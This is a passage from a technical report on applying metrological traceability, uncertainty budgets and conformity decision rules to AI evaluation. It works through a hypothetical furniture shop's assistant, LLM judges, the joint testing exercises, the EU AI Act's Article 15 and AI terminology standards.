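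In AI governance, "traceability" usually means keeping records. The EU AI Act uses the word this way when it requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. In *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) describe a related meaning, the ability to trace cause and effect inside an AI application to prevent bias or drift in its output.

Records are useful, but metrological traceability requires more. If the furniture shop logs every request, reply and model version, an auditor can reconstruct what happened but can't tell whether the shop's verdicts would agree with anyone else's. For that, the auditor needs comparisons with a reference and an uncertainty for each. Because people in AI could confuse this meaning of traceability with record-keeping nearly everywhere, they should follow JCGM's recommendation to use the full term "metrological traceability" where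 confusion is possible.

### References without an SI unit

The reference at the top of a chain can be a test procedure rather than the kilogram or another unit of the SI, the international system of units. In a Rockwell hardness test, a machine presses a hard point into a piece of metal and measures how deep it goes. Hardness in this sense depends on the agreed test, as petrol's octane number does, so the chain ends at the test procedure.

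Clinical chemists also use materials as references. A laboratory can buy blood serum with a certified cholesterol concentration and use it to calibrate its equipment. For chorionic gonadotropin, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, the World Health Organization distributes glass ampoules of a standard preparation. It assigned 179 International Units to each ampoule of its fifth standard, from 2013. A laboratory that reports a patient's hormone level in these units is comparing the patient's blood, through one or more calibrations, with the contents of the ampoules.

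This works only if the reference material behaves like real samples, a property chemists call *commutability*. Suppose procedures A and B agree on every patient's blood, but B reads 10% low on freeze-dried serum. A laboratory that calibrates B with the serum will scale up all of B's readings, making every patient's result about 11% too high (1/0.9), even though the certificate is correct and the laboratory followed the instructions. To find the error, the laboratory has to run both procedures on patients' samples and on the serum, then check whether A's and B's results are related in the same way for both materials.

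### A chain for the shop's assistant

Suppose the shop wants to know what share of requests its assistant handles correctly, based on a test of 10,000 requests. Its staff can't judge that many, so the shop uses a second language model as an *automated judge* ("LLM-as-a-judge"). The judge is now a measuring instrument, and the shop can calibrate it.

The reference at the top of the chain is a written judging procedure, which has the same role as the hardness procedure. It has to be detailed enough for a trained person to reach a verdict without asking its author. The rules will still not cover some answers. If these make up 2% of all answers, the score could vary by 2 points depending on how people judge them, which gives a standard uncertainty of 2/√12, or about 0.6 points.

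An expert panel then applies the procedure. Another panel with the same instructions would reach somewhat different verdicts. Suppose earlier comparisons suggest that scores based on different panels have a standard deviation of 2 points.

The panel's verdicts on 500 answers form the **reference set**, which serves the same purpose as the inspector's metal weight. The shop runs the automated judge on the same answers. Suppose the panel finds 400 answers right and 100 wrong, and the judge accepts 380 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is then 95% and its *false-positive rate*, α, is 20%.

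The judge then accepts 83% of the 10,000 new answers. This is its reading, and like the scale's reading it needs a correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge accepts a share q = sθ + α(1 − θ), so

> θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Here θ is (0.83 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 84%. The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel at this accuracy. If the assistant were right only half the time, the judge would accept 57.5% of its answers.

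Published scores often omit the uncertainty of this correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the interval should cover both the test answers and the calibration answers. For the shop, the 10,000 new answers contribute 0.5 points, while the estimates of s and α, which rest on only 500 answers, contribute 1.5 points. The whole chain then looks like this:

| Link | Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty (points) |
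|---|---|---|
| Judging procedure | Answers that the rules don't settle | 0.6 |
| Expert panel | Another panel would judge differently | 2.0 |
| Reference set and calibration of the judge | s and α estimated from 500 answers | 1.5 |
| Score | Choice of the 10,000 requests | 0.5 |
| Combined | | 2.6 |

The shop can report 84 ± 5.2%, with k = 2. If it had treated the judge's verdicts as the truth, it would have reported 83 ± 0.8%. As with D, more testing would hardly help, because the large entries are near the top of the chain, whereas the parcel's chain had its smallest entries there. The shop would do better to spend the money on a second panel.

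A judge can agree with people often and still be as uninformative as the program that always answers "benign". A judge that accepts everything agrees with the panel on 80% of the reference set, but its results make the formula divide by zero. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a related problem when 12 language models marked 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks differed by up to 219 points. A correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 200 points off every essay. Averaging repeated marks made each model more consistent but no more accurate.

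### Test items that leak

According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark that surveyors used as a reference point for heights. Measuring a hill against the mark doesn't change the hill, but an AI benchmark can change the model it measures, because training data collected from the web may include the test questions and their answers.

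The answers in a leaked test are still correct, but the test no longer behaves like real use, so one can think of a leak as a loss of commutability. A model's score is a fair guide to its performance on similar new questions if it has never seen the test questions, but is too high if it has learned them, as with the 200 leaked questions in the robustness example. The same test can therefore be a good reference for one model and a bad one for another, and a ranking that includes both is unreliable.

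Leaks can also affect the judge. If its training data included the panel's verdicts, it will do better on the reference set than on new answers, and the shop will put the wrong s and α into the formula. JCGM's 2023 draft gives an example of "examination calibration" (calibration for labels) in which an optical system and a neural network become able to recognise written characters. The example doesn't separate training the network from measuring how often it is right, but an automated judge needs different data for each step.

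Keeping test items secret prevents most leaks, but then outsiders can't check the items. One compromise is for an independent body to hold the items and run the tests itself, much as national laboratories keep their standards and issue certificates to everyone else.

### A judge that changes

A metal weight stays much the same from year to year, but a provider can update a rented AI judge at any time. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of version or generation shifted the average mark, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two years could have concluded that its pupils had become much worse at writing. One provider withdrew access to its model partway through the study.

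Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- *Origin*: the new judge is more lenient or stricter throughout, like a scale whose zero has moved. The tester can recalibrate it. This was mostly what happened with Qwen 3.6, which was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
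- *Order*: the new judge ranks the items differently. No correction to the old scores will recover the new ranking, so the tester must score everything again.
- *Resolution*: the new judge gives nearly everything the same score. The tester should not use it.

Mistral-Small 3.2 had the third problem. It gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. A tester reading its comments might not have noticed, since they were still specific to each proposal. The model still told items apart when it reviewed code, so a judge's calibration applies to a kind of task and not to the model in general.

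The shop can easily check for these faults by having the judge rescore a saved set of answers at intervals. If the scores move by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge has changed. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest needed about 100. Recalibrating against human marks reduced the false decline of 133 points to almost nothing, but it didn't remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls to the judge before anyone relies on a new version. They set their thresholds after seeing some of the data, so the exact rule needs more testing, although it also gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

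### Reference items unlike real use

Zhang and Yang's third model shows how a reference set can lead to a wrong correction. On a small reference set, which included proposals chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations. On the larger pool of proposals, the difference was 0.11 and could have been zero. A tester who corrected Gemma 4's scores by 0.30 would probably have made them worse. The problem resembles the one with the freeze-dried serum, because the relation between the two instruments was different for the reference items and the ordinary ones.

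The shop could have the same problem. Suppose it built its reference set from an older assistant that wrote short replies, and the new assistant writes long, polite ones. If the judge accepts 35% of wrong answers when they are long and polite, instead of 20%, the true score is (0.83 − 0.35)/(0.95 − 0.35), or 80%. The shop would report 84%, and could not detect the mistake from its calibration data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) acknowledges that its own diagnostic checks would miss this kind of mismatch.

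The chemists' remedy works here too. The panel can judge a random sample of the new assistant's answers, and the shop can compare the judge's s and α on that sample with the values from the reference set. A few hundred answers would reveal a large difference but not a small one, because most of a good assistant's answers are right, and right answers give no information about α.

### Panels that disagree: the joint testing exercises

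An international network of government institutes that test advanced AI has tried something close to this chain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises: a pilot by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. It found no later exercise.

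*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language tests from the second exercise. Singapore's institute gave two models prompts in ten languages to see whether they would help with harms such as crime or breaches of privacy. An automated judge and human annotators then decided whether each reply was acceptable, and they disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Where they disagreed, the reply often opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

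The third exercise used harder material. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, in which two AI agents could use simulated tools to commit fraud or leak private information. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

A disagreement rate is not enough to correct a score. Suppose people pass an agent on 40% of tasks and the judge disagrees with them on 30%. If the judge is too lenient in every disagreement, its pass rate will be 70%. If the disagreements are evenly split between too lenient and too strict, its pass rate will be 40%. The shop's formula therefore needs the two error rates separately. Seah and colleagues found that the judges were usually too lenient, so uncorrected pass rates would probably have been too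 high. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than people.

The human verdicts, which served as the reference, were also uncertain. In the second exercise, some annotators changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. In the third, they differed over questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Better instructions would settle some of these cases, but in others the right answer depends on the country. Canada's annotators pointed out that one prompt about copying *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016.

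The design makes this uncertainty hard to estimate. Singapore ran the main tests, and each institute judged the languages its staff knew. A difference between the Korean and French scores could therefore come from the models, the translations or the annotators. To separate these, several institutes would have to judge the same items. Australia, Japan and South Korea did check Singapore's verdicts on the English tasks, and in the second exercise Australia and Japan reran tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese. But the main results of both exercises come from a single run.

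Metrologists have a tool for such comparisons, the *travelling standard*, which laboratories send to one another so that each can measure the same thing. The institutes could do this by sending every panel the same 200 saved transcripts in English. The spread of the panels' results would supply the largest entry in the shop's table, for which at present a tester mostly has to guess. (In fairness, both reports describe the exercises as a way to improve methods and give less weight to the scores.)

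### What metrology institutes are doing

National metrology institutes already maintain chains of traceability for physical quantities, and several now work on AI. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes that the institutes supply quality-assured benchmark datasets based on calibrated measurements. This suits AI that analyses instrument readings, because a dataset can get its traceability from the equipment that recorded it. NPL has worked on European projects of this kind, on heart traces, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen.

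NPL says that institutes like itself, France's LNE and Germany's PTB have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and it thinks the continuing assessment of AI products is probably a job for others. It also says most institutes lack expertise in the social side of AI, which matters for the shop's chain because its top link is a rule about how to treat customers.

PTB's TraCIM service provides test datasets for checking software that evaluates measurements. Zeuner and Couvreur of METAS, the Swiss institute, suggest that a scheme for verifying AI in metrology could build on it. Their own scheme, still under development, would check an application's desired properties, such as transparency and fairness, in 15 steps from design to disposal. Manufacturers could state their own interpretation of each property. Two products could then pass with different meanings of "fairness",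 so the scheme would establish that each product meets its maker's description but wouldn't make the products comparable.

The most direct attempt to fill the gap is *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a call for research proposals from EURAMET, the European association of metrology institutes. It states that the lack of generally accepted metrics is holding back standards for AI testing, and offers up to €2.6 million for a project of up to three years. The project should develop a common way to assess the uncertainty of AI outputs, try it on at least three uses and set up benchmark procedures with standardised real-world data. Most of the call's examples are medical or industrial, and none involve chatbots.

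Even metrologists use "traceability" loosely when they write about AI. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* summarises a report that NPL published in March 2026. One of the report's five principles calls for continuous assurance "with traceability and feedback loops". Traceability here seems to mean being able to follow a system through its life, not a chain of calibrations.

### Whether to call it traceability

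AI results can arguably be metrologically traceable in the same way as measurements of hardness or hormone levels. The drafts of VIM4 support this view. JCGM's 2023 draft defines *examination traceability*, which links a label to a reference through a chain of examination calibrations, and ISO/IEC's 2026 draft keeps the entry. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory identifies a fish by comparing its DNA with a reference database of known species. The reference could also be an authenticated sample or an agreed procedure. Bilson and colleagues go further and treat a series of data-processing steps as a traceability chain, in which a classifier can be a link if it outputs its uncertainty.

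ISO also publishes standards for reference materials. *Reference materials* (2016) covers the traceability of the quantity values assigned to them, and the newer ISO 33406 covers the production of materials with qualitative properties, such as the species of a fish.

The opposing view is that the word implies a stable, shared reference, which AI testing rarely has. Laboratories in different countries can run the same hardness test and compare their numbers, but a judging procedure depends on how people interpret it, and few testers have checked whether two panels interpret theirs the same way. JCGM's draft also requires the reference to have an uncertainty, which most benchmark labels lack. Its definition of *reference data* requires an identified source, critical evaluation and verified accuracy. Many benchmarks would fail the accuracy requirement, given the rates of wrong labels in well-known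 test sets.

The first view seems right about what is possible and the second about most current practice. The shop could justifiably call its 84% "traceable to the shop's judging procedure, version 2", provided it keeps that version fixed, states the uncertainty of every link and lets others apply the procedure. The claim would be modest, because JCGM treats results as comparable only if they are traceable to the same reference. A competitor's 88% under its own procedure would therefore not show which assistant is better. An auditor who sees "traceable" in a report on AI should ask what the result is traceable to, and if the answer is a set of logs, "documented" is the better word.

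## Declaring a value and deciding whether it passes

The furniture shop's supplier now has a measured value for D, a drop of 5.0 percentage points when people reword requests, with a standard uncertainty of 1.6 points. To decide whether the assistant is good enough, somebody still has to set a limit on the drop and say how sure they want to be that the true value is within it. European law has so far left both decisions open.

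### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout a system's life, but gives no figures (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The preamble adds only that the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*).

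Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must also declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. This duty doesn't cover robustness, so a provider can fulfil it without publishing any figure like D. Recital 74 is broader and calls for the expected level of "performance metrics" and for information free of misleading statements, but recitals explain a law and don't create duties of their own.

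A declared accuracy can be a measured value or a lower bound. Suppose a program reads 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen scans correctly. If the provider declares "95%", there is about an even chance that the program's accuracy on all such scans is lower. To be 95% sure that the accuracy is no lower than declared, the provider can claim only "at least 93.9%". The Act doesn't specify which of these a "level" is, so a careful provider would give the measured value and its uncertainty.

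Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, with a later date for some products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The wording of Article 15 stays the same. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws that protect people equally well can replace parts of the Act's requirements, including Article 15.

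Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". Recital 74 mentions EU law on measuring instruments in this context. That law sets maximum permissible errors for a post-office scale, but there are no comparable limits for AI.

The Commission's work so far bears on this task only indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, reviewed the weaknesses of AI benchmarks and possible policy remedies (*AI benchmarking*, 2025). It also coordinated experts on assessment methods (Joint Research Centre, 2025), but for general-purpose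 models, which a different chapter of the Act covers. The closest match is probably the European metrology institutes' call for research on benchmarking AI, which lists the European and international committees on AI standards among the EURAMET project's intended users. The EU co-funds the partnership behind the call, whose expected budget is about €690 million according to EURAMET. However, this is a research project, and providers can't use its results yet.

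Some national authorities have filled part of the gap. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published a non-binding guide to robustness, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). One of its examples is a system that detects false crime reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks whether the system's answers stay much the same. Under the guide, providers should also document their thresholds. A provider who follows it will have a test result and a threshold, and will then need a rule for comparing them.

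### Two limits and two kinds of mistake

Metrologists have such rules for physical products. JCGM's 2012 guide on conformity assessment distinguishes a *tolerance limit* on the true value from an *acceptance limit* on the measured value. For example, a regulation may allow waste water to contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. An inspector can't observe the true concentration, so they compare the measured value with an acceptance limit, which may be stricter or more lenient than this tolerance limit. The interval between the two limits is the *guard band*. A *decision rule* is a documented rule for taking measurement uncertainty into account when accepting or rejecting an item.

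An inspector can wrongly pass water that contains too much mercury or wrongly fail water that is within the limit. JCGM calls the probability of a wrong pass the *consumer's risk* and that of a wrong failure the *producer's risk*, after the people who often bear the cost. The choice of acceptance limit determines how the two risks compare:

- *Simple acceptance* uses the same value for both limits. If a measured value is almost exactly at the limit, the verdict has about a 50% chance of being wrong. The parties therefore usually agree on a maximum uncertainty as well. One rule for checking measuring instruments requires the expanded uncertainty (k = 2) to be no more than a third of the largest permitted error.
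- *Guarded acceptance* makes the acceptance limit stricter than the tolerance limit. The default in ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts and measuring equipment, is a guard band as wide as the expanded uncertainty. This keeps the chance that an accepted item is outside the limit to 2.3% at most.
- *Guarded rejection* makes the acceptance limit more lenient. Suppose police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If they want to be 99.9% sure before issuing a ticket, they should issue one only from about 107 km/h.

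For a given measurement, moving the acceptance limit reduces one risk and increases the other. Reducing both takes a better measurement.

### The verdict on D

The shop's assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so its limit would come from the contract. Suppose the shop and the supplier agree that D may be at most 7 points, and that the assistant passes only if the chance that the true drop exceeds 7 points is no more than 5%. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, includes worked examples of this kind of rule.

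The calculation assumes that the values one could reasonably attribute to D follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the measured value. The probability that D is within the limit is then

> p = Φ((T − y) / u)

where T is the tolerance limit, y the measured value and u the standard uncertainty. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. It reaches 95% at z = 1.64, so the acceptance limit is T − 1.64u. The result depends on which uncertainties the tester includes:

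| Uncertainty included | u (points) | Acceptance limit (points) | Chance that D is above 7 | Verdict on 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.94 | 5.5 | 2% | Pass |
| Full budget | 1.6 | 4.4 | 10% | Fail |

The assistant, the requests and the measured drop are the same in both rows. A supplier who publishes only an ordinary statistical error bar passes, while one who also includes the uncertainty from the judges and the writers fails. An auditor should therefore look for missing entries in the uncertainty budget before checking the arithmetic.

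The supplier could pass with the original 1,000 requests by halving the uncertainties from judging and rewording. This would raise the acceptance limit to 5.1 points, above the measured drop of 5.0. Increasing the test to 100,000 requests instead would raise the limit only to 4.9 points, which is still too low.

The normal distribution is a reasonable assumption here because three unrelated sources of similar size contribute to the uncertainty, and their sum is usually close to normal. It is less suitable when the uncertainty is estimated from very few observations. In JCGM's example, a laboratory that tests animals for a banned steroid has estimated its uncertainty from only ten samples, so it uses a factor of 1.83 instead of 1.64. With that factor, the acceptance limit for D would be 4.1 points.

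The calculation also assumes that the tester knew little about D beforehand. If earlier versions of the assistant had reliably shown drops of about 3 points, the chance that this version's drop exceeds 7 points would be less than 10%. JCGM has formulas for including such knowledge. An auditor should be cautious about using them for AI, since a new version can behave quite differently and the supplier may choose which earlier results to mention.

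The guide covers only quantities defined well enough to have essentially one true value. The contract therefore has to specify whether the 7-point limit applies to the average drop over all teams of writers or to nearly every team's drop.

Repeated testing can also defeat the rule. An assistant whose true drop is exactly 7 points has a 5% chance of passing one test. If the supplier can run ten independent tests and report only the best, the chance rises to 40%. The supplier should therefore report every test, including those it ran before changing the assistant.

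### The thresholds in the draft on neural networks

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a simpler rule, which only requires the measured drop in performance to be below a threshold set in advance. It applies the same rule to the share of failed tests and the estimated probability of failure, and requires the tester to justify the thresholds in the documentation. The shop's assistant passes because its measured drop of 5.0 is below the threshold of 7, and it would also pass with a drop of 6.9.

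No clause in the draft, including the last one, on deliberate attacks, requires the tester to state the uncertainty of a measured drop or to allow for it in the verdict. The draft does discuss uncertainty in places. One method tests the hypothesis that a network's probability of failure is below a critical level. An example in the chapter on data mentions confidence intervals for a network that developers retrain many times on resampled data. Other passages discuss the uncertainty of a network's predictions.

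In JCGM's terms this is simple acceptance, but without the usual maximum uncertainty. If the shop applied the rule for measuring instruments, it would require an expanded uncertainty of no more than a third of 7 points, or 2.3. The supplier's expanded uncertainty is 3.2, so the result would not qualify for simple acceptance.

Without a maximum allowed measurement uncertainty, a supplier with a poor system has the best chance of passing if it runs a small test. Suppose the true drop is 8 points, sampling is the only source of uncertainty, and results vary between requests as much as in the shop's test. The chance of measuring a drop of less than 7 points is below 0.1% with 10,000 requests and about 37% with 100. An appendix to UKAS's guide covers the problem with rules that ignore measurement uncertainty.

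If an organisation has not set a threshold when it starts planning the system, the draft lets it do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It can then see roughly how the system performs before choosing the threshold. That is sensible for a new kind of system, for which nobody knows what is achievable, but the documentation should show whether the threshold or the evaluation came first.

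The draft also requires organisations to keep testing a system against the same thresholds while it is in use. A system close to its threshold could pass one month and fail the next, even if neither the system nor its users had changed. If each month's report included the uncertainty of the results, the organisation would be less likely to mistake the change in result for a fault or a repair.

The drafters could easily correct these problems by adding a requirement to report the uncertainty of each measured value and to choose a decision rule before testing. They would not need to prescribe a particular rule, because the right one depends on the consequences of a mistake.

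### Who should bear the uncertainty

Under guarded acceptance, the supplier is at a disadvantage when the evidence is unclear. An assistant with a true drop of 5 points is well within the shop's limit, but it has about a 65% chance of failing under the 5% rule. Guarded rejection puts the public at a disadvantage instead, because if the shop had to be 95% sure of a breach before rejecting the assistant, it would have to accept any measured drop up to 9.6 points.

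There are good reasons to put the burden of uncertainty on the provider before a system goes on sale. The provider can reduce the uncertainty by running a larger test and using judges who know the rules better, but the people affected by the system can't. The provider would also have less reason to test well if the uncertainty counted in its favour.

An authority that wants to fine a provider or withdraw its system is more like the police with the radar, because it is accusing someone and should be fairly sure before it acts. Using guarded acceptance before sale and guarded rejection for penalties seems fair, but it leaves a wide gap. For D, a measured drop between 4.4 and 9.6 points would be too high for the supplier to show compliance and too low for the authority to show a breach. The authority could order a better test in such cases.

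The choice of 5% is also a judgement about how much worse a wrong pass is than a wrong failure. If a wrong pass is K times as bad, passing the system has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a breach is below 1/(1 + K). A maximum of 5% therefore fits cases where a wrong pass is 19 times as bad. D has a 10% chance of being over the limit, so rejecting the assistant makes sense if a wrong pass is more than about nine times as bad.

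That may be too strict for a furniture shop. A wrong pass means some mishandled orders, and a wrong failure means answering customers by hand for longer. The shop might reasonably accept a 20% risk, which would put the acceptance limit at 5.7 points and let the assistant pass. For the program that looks for melanomas, a wrong pass could lead to deaths, but so could a wrong failure if patients then had to wait months for a specialist. Because either mistake can harm the public, a regulator that considers only wrong passes may choose too strict a rule.

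Small suppliers also complain that they can't afford the tests that would narrow their guard bands. An independent body could help by measuring once, for everybody, how much teams of writers and panels of judges differ under a common procedure. Each supplier could then use those figures in its uncertainty budget.

### Whether guard bands reward vague limits

A guard band can be applied only to a numerical limit on a specified quantity. A supplier that promises D is at most 7 points has to measure D, account for the uncertainty and risk failing. It could avoid that risk by promising "an appropriate level of robustness", which an auditor cannot compare with a measured value. Strict decision rules could therefore discourage suppliers from committing to numbers.

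A half-specified limit gives the supplier a similar advantage. Suppose the contract says only that performance may drop by at most 7 points "when customers word their requests differently". The supplier can choose typing errors from the three laboratories' readings, because a computer can add them consistently and with little effort. The system then passes with a drop of 1 point.

This objection is correct if the auditor accepts the supplier's reading of the contract, but much weaker if the auditor includes definitional uncertainty in the budget. The vague wording alone has a standard uncertainty of 2.6 points. If that replaces the 1.0 for rewording, the total is 2.9 points and the acceptance limit falls to 2.3. The best estimate should also allow for all the readings, not just the easiest one. A supplier can then widen its margin by describing the quantity more precisely, which the shop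 wants to encourage.

Guard bands can't prevent the parties from choosing a lenient limit. If the supplier persuades the shop to accept 8 points instead of 7, the acceptance limit becomes 5.4 and the assistant passes. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, and no measurement can show that 7 is right. The shop can at least ask what the limit is based on, which might be the number of mishandled orders its staff can correct in a day. For high-risk systems, someone other than the provider should set or approve the limit, but Article 15 does not yet give a figure to start from.

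### A declaration an auditor could check

Other buyers may prefer different limits, so a declaration should give them enough information to decide for themselves whether the value passes. The example below is for the shop's assistant, with invented dates. It gives both shares of correct answers and the drop, and lists each uncertainty separately.

> D is the drop, in percentage points, in the share of requests handled correctly after rewording, as defined in annex 1 of the contract and averaged over all teams of writers who follow its instructions. The supplier tested assistant version 3.2 once, on 1,000 requests, from 8 to 19 June 2026, using the settings and standing instructions in annex 1. The assistant handled 92.0% of requests correctly as written and 87.0% after rewording, so D = 5.0 points. The reference is the shop's judging procedure, version 2. The standard uncertainty is 1.6 points,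 from sampling (0.94), judging (0.8) and rewording (1.0), treated as unrelated, and annex 2 gives the evidence for each. Under the limit and decision rule agreed on 25 May 2026, D may be at most 7 points, and the assistant passes if the chance that D is higher is no more than 5%, assuming a normal distribution. The acceptance limit is therefore 4.4 points. The assistant fails because the chance that D is above 7 points is about 10%. The auditor may inspect all requests, rewordings, replies and judgments until June 2028.

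## Judging the current AI terminology standards

The declaration for the shop's assistant doesn't contain the word "robust". The supplier could leave it out because an annex to the contract defines D in full. A good standard would have saved the two parties some of that work by listing the details a claim about robustness needs. To judge whether the current AI standards do this, we need tests for telling a good definition from a bad one, and terminologists have already worked out most of these.

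### Nine tests for a definition

The VIM's rules about naming a parent concept and avoiding circularity follow ISO 704, a standard for writing definitions. Mari, a member of the VIM's working group, adds criteria from his own experience. The definitions in a vocabulary should not contradict one another, should fit the way scientists and engineers use the words, and should commit readers to as little philosophy as possible. The vocabulary should also have *closure*, his term for defining every specialist term used in its definitions. He accepts that editors sometimes have to give up one criterion to satisfy another.

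Drafters easily fail these tests. The European draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (May 2026), defines traceability as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". This is little help to someone who doesn't know what traceability means, because the definition relies on the word "trace". A note to the entry is more useful because it describes reconstructing from the logs how the system was working. The draft also defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness" but has no entry for accuracy.

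The earlier steps in turning a word into something an auditor can check suggest three more tests. An entry for a property such as accuracy or robustness should state what is compared, under which conditions, and against what reference. It can leave out the details. For example, "under specified conditions" is enough, because anyone who uses the definition must then specify the conditions.

The table below applies these three tests and gives the main problem under all nine tests. The international entries come from ISO/IEC 22989 (*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, 2022), ISO/IEC 25059, and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 (*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, 2025). The American entries come from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), because NIST's separate glossary mostly collects rival definitions without choosing between them.

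| Word and document | Definition, shortened | What is compared? | Conditions? | Reference? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, ISO/IEC 22989 and 24029-3 draft | Maintaining the level of performance "under any circumstances" | Yes | No | Implied | No system can meet it |
| Robustness, ISO/IEC 25059 draft | Maintaining correct results "under any circumstances" | Yes | No | Implied | Broader than its parent concept, reliability |
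| Robustness, NIST | Maintaining the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Yes | No | Implied | Almost any system can meet it |
| Accuracy, ISO/IEC 22989 | No section in the chapter on trustworthiness | – | – | – | The introduction relies on the word |
| Functional correctness, ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Correct results "with the needed degree of precision" | Yes | No | Implied | "Precision" has other meanings |
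| Accuracy, NIST | Closeness of results to true values, or to values accepted as true | Yes | No | Yes | No mention of which cases count |
| Reliability, ISO/IEC 22989 | "Consistent intended behaviour and results" | Unclear | No | Implied | Mixes repeatability with correctness |
| Reliability, ISO/IEC 25059 draft | Performing specified functions under specified conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrower than one of its own components |
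| Reliability, NIST | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hours suit machines better than chatbots |
| Resilience, ISO/IEC 22989 | Recovering quickly after an incident | Yes | Partly | Implied | "Quickly" has no scale |
| Resilience, NIST | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, or degrading gracefully | Partly | No | Implied | Overlaps with robustness |
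| Stability, ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft | "Invariant output under specified perturbations" | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, if nobody takes it to mean correctness |

The substitution rule reveals a further problem with "any circumstances". The AI Act and CEN-CENELEC both define performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". If we substitute both definitions into the one for robustness, a robust system must stay able to do its job in specific conditions under any circumstances. Outside those conditions, the system has no intended purpose to achieve. The definition therefore either contradicts itself or covers only the specified conditions, and in the second case a robust system is simply one that performs well. The ISO/IEC draft avoids this by treating performance as a quantitative measure of how well a system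 turns inputs into outputs, but a European provider may have to work with both meanings.

NIST's wording, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Two kinds of bad lighting already count as "a variety of circumstances", so a supplier could meet the definition with a very small test.

NIST's definition of accuracy is the best of the three. People on either side of the dispute over true values can accept it because it allows for both true values and accepted ones, although it doesn't specify who has to accept them. A new edition of ISO/IEC 22989 may fill that standard's gap on accuracy, but in July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the 2022 edition. In ISO/IEC 25059, "precision" seems to mean how exact an answer has to be, which differs from the term's meanings in metrology and machine learning.

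The definitions of reliability are best where the drafters borrowed from engineering. NIST's definition calls for a stated time and stated conditions, so a buyer can see at once when a supplier has left them out.

Resilience has at least two meanings, which are recovering after a failure and continuing to work through one. Suppose the shop's order database goes down for ten minutes. One assistant keeps working from a saved copy, and another stops but is working again a second after the database returns. The second fits ISO/IEC 22989, which defines resilience as the ability to recover. The first never stopped, so it had nothing to recover from, but it is resilient under NIST's definition. The AI Act is closer to NIST, since a paragraph on robustness in Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. ISO/IEC 25059 calls the ability to recover "recoverability"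 and puts it under reliability.

### Clashes with metrology

Some AI terms are clear enough within one document but clash with the same words elsewhere. "Sensitivity" is the worst case:

| Where | What "sensitivity" means | Which is better? |
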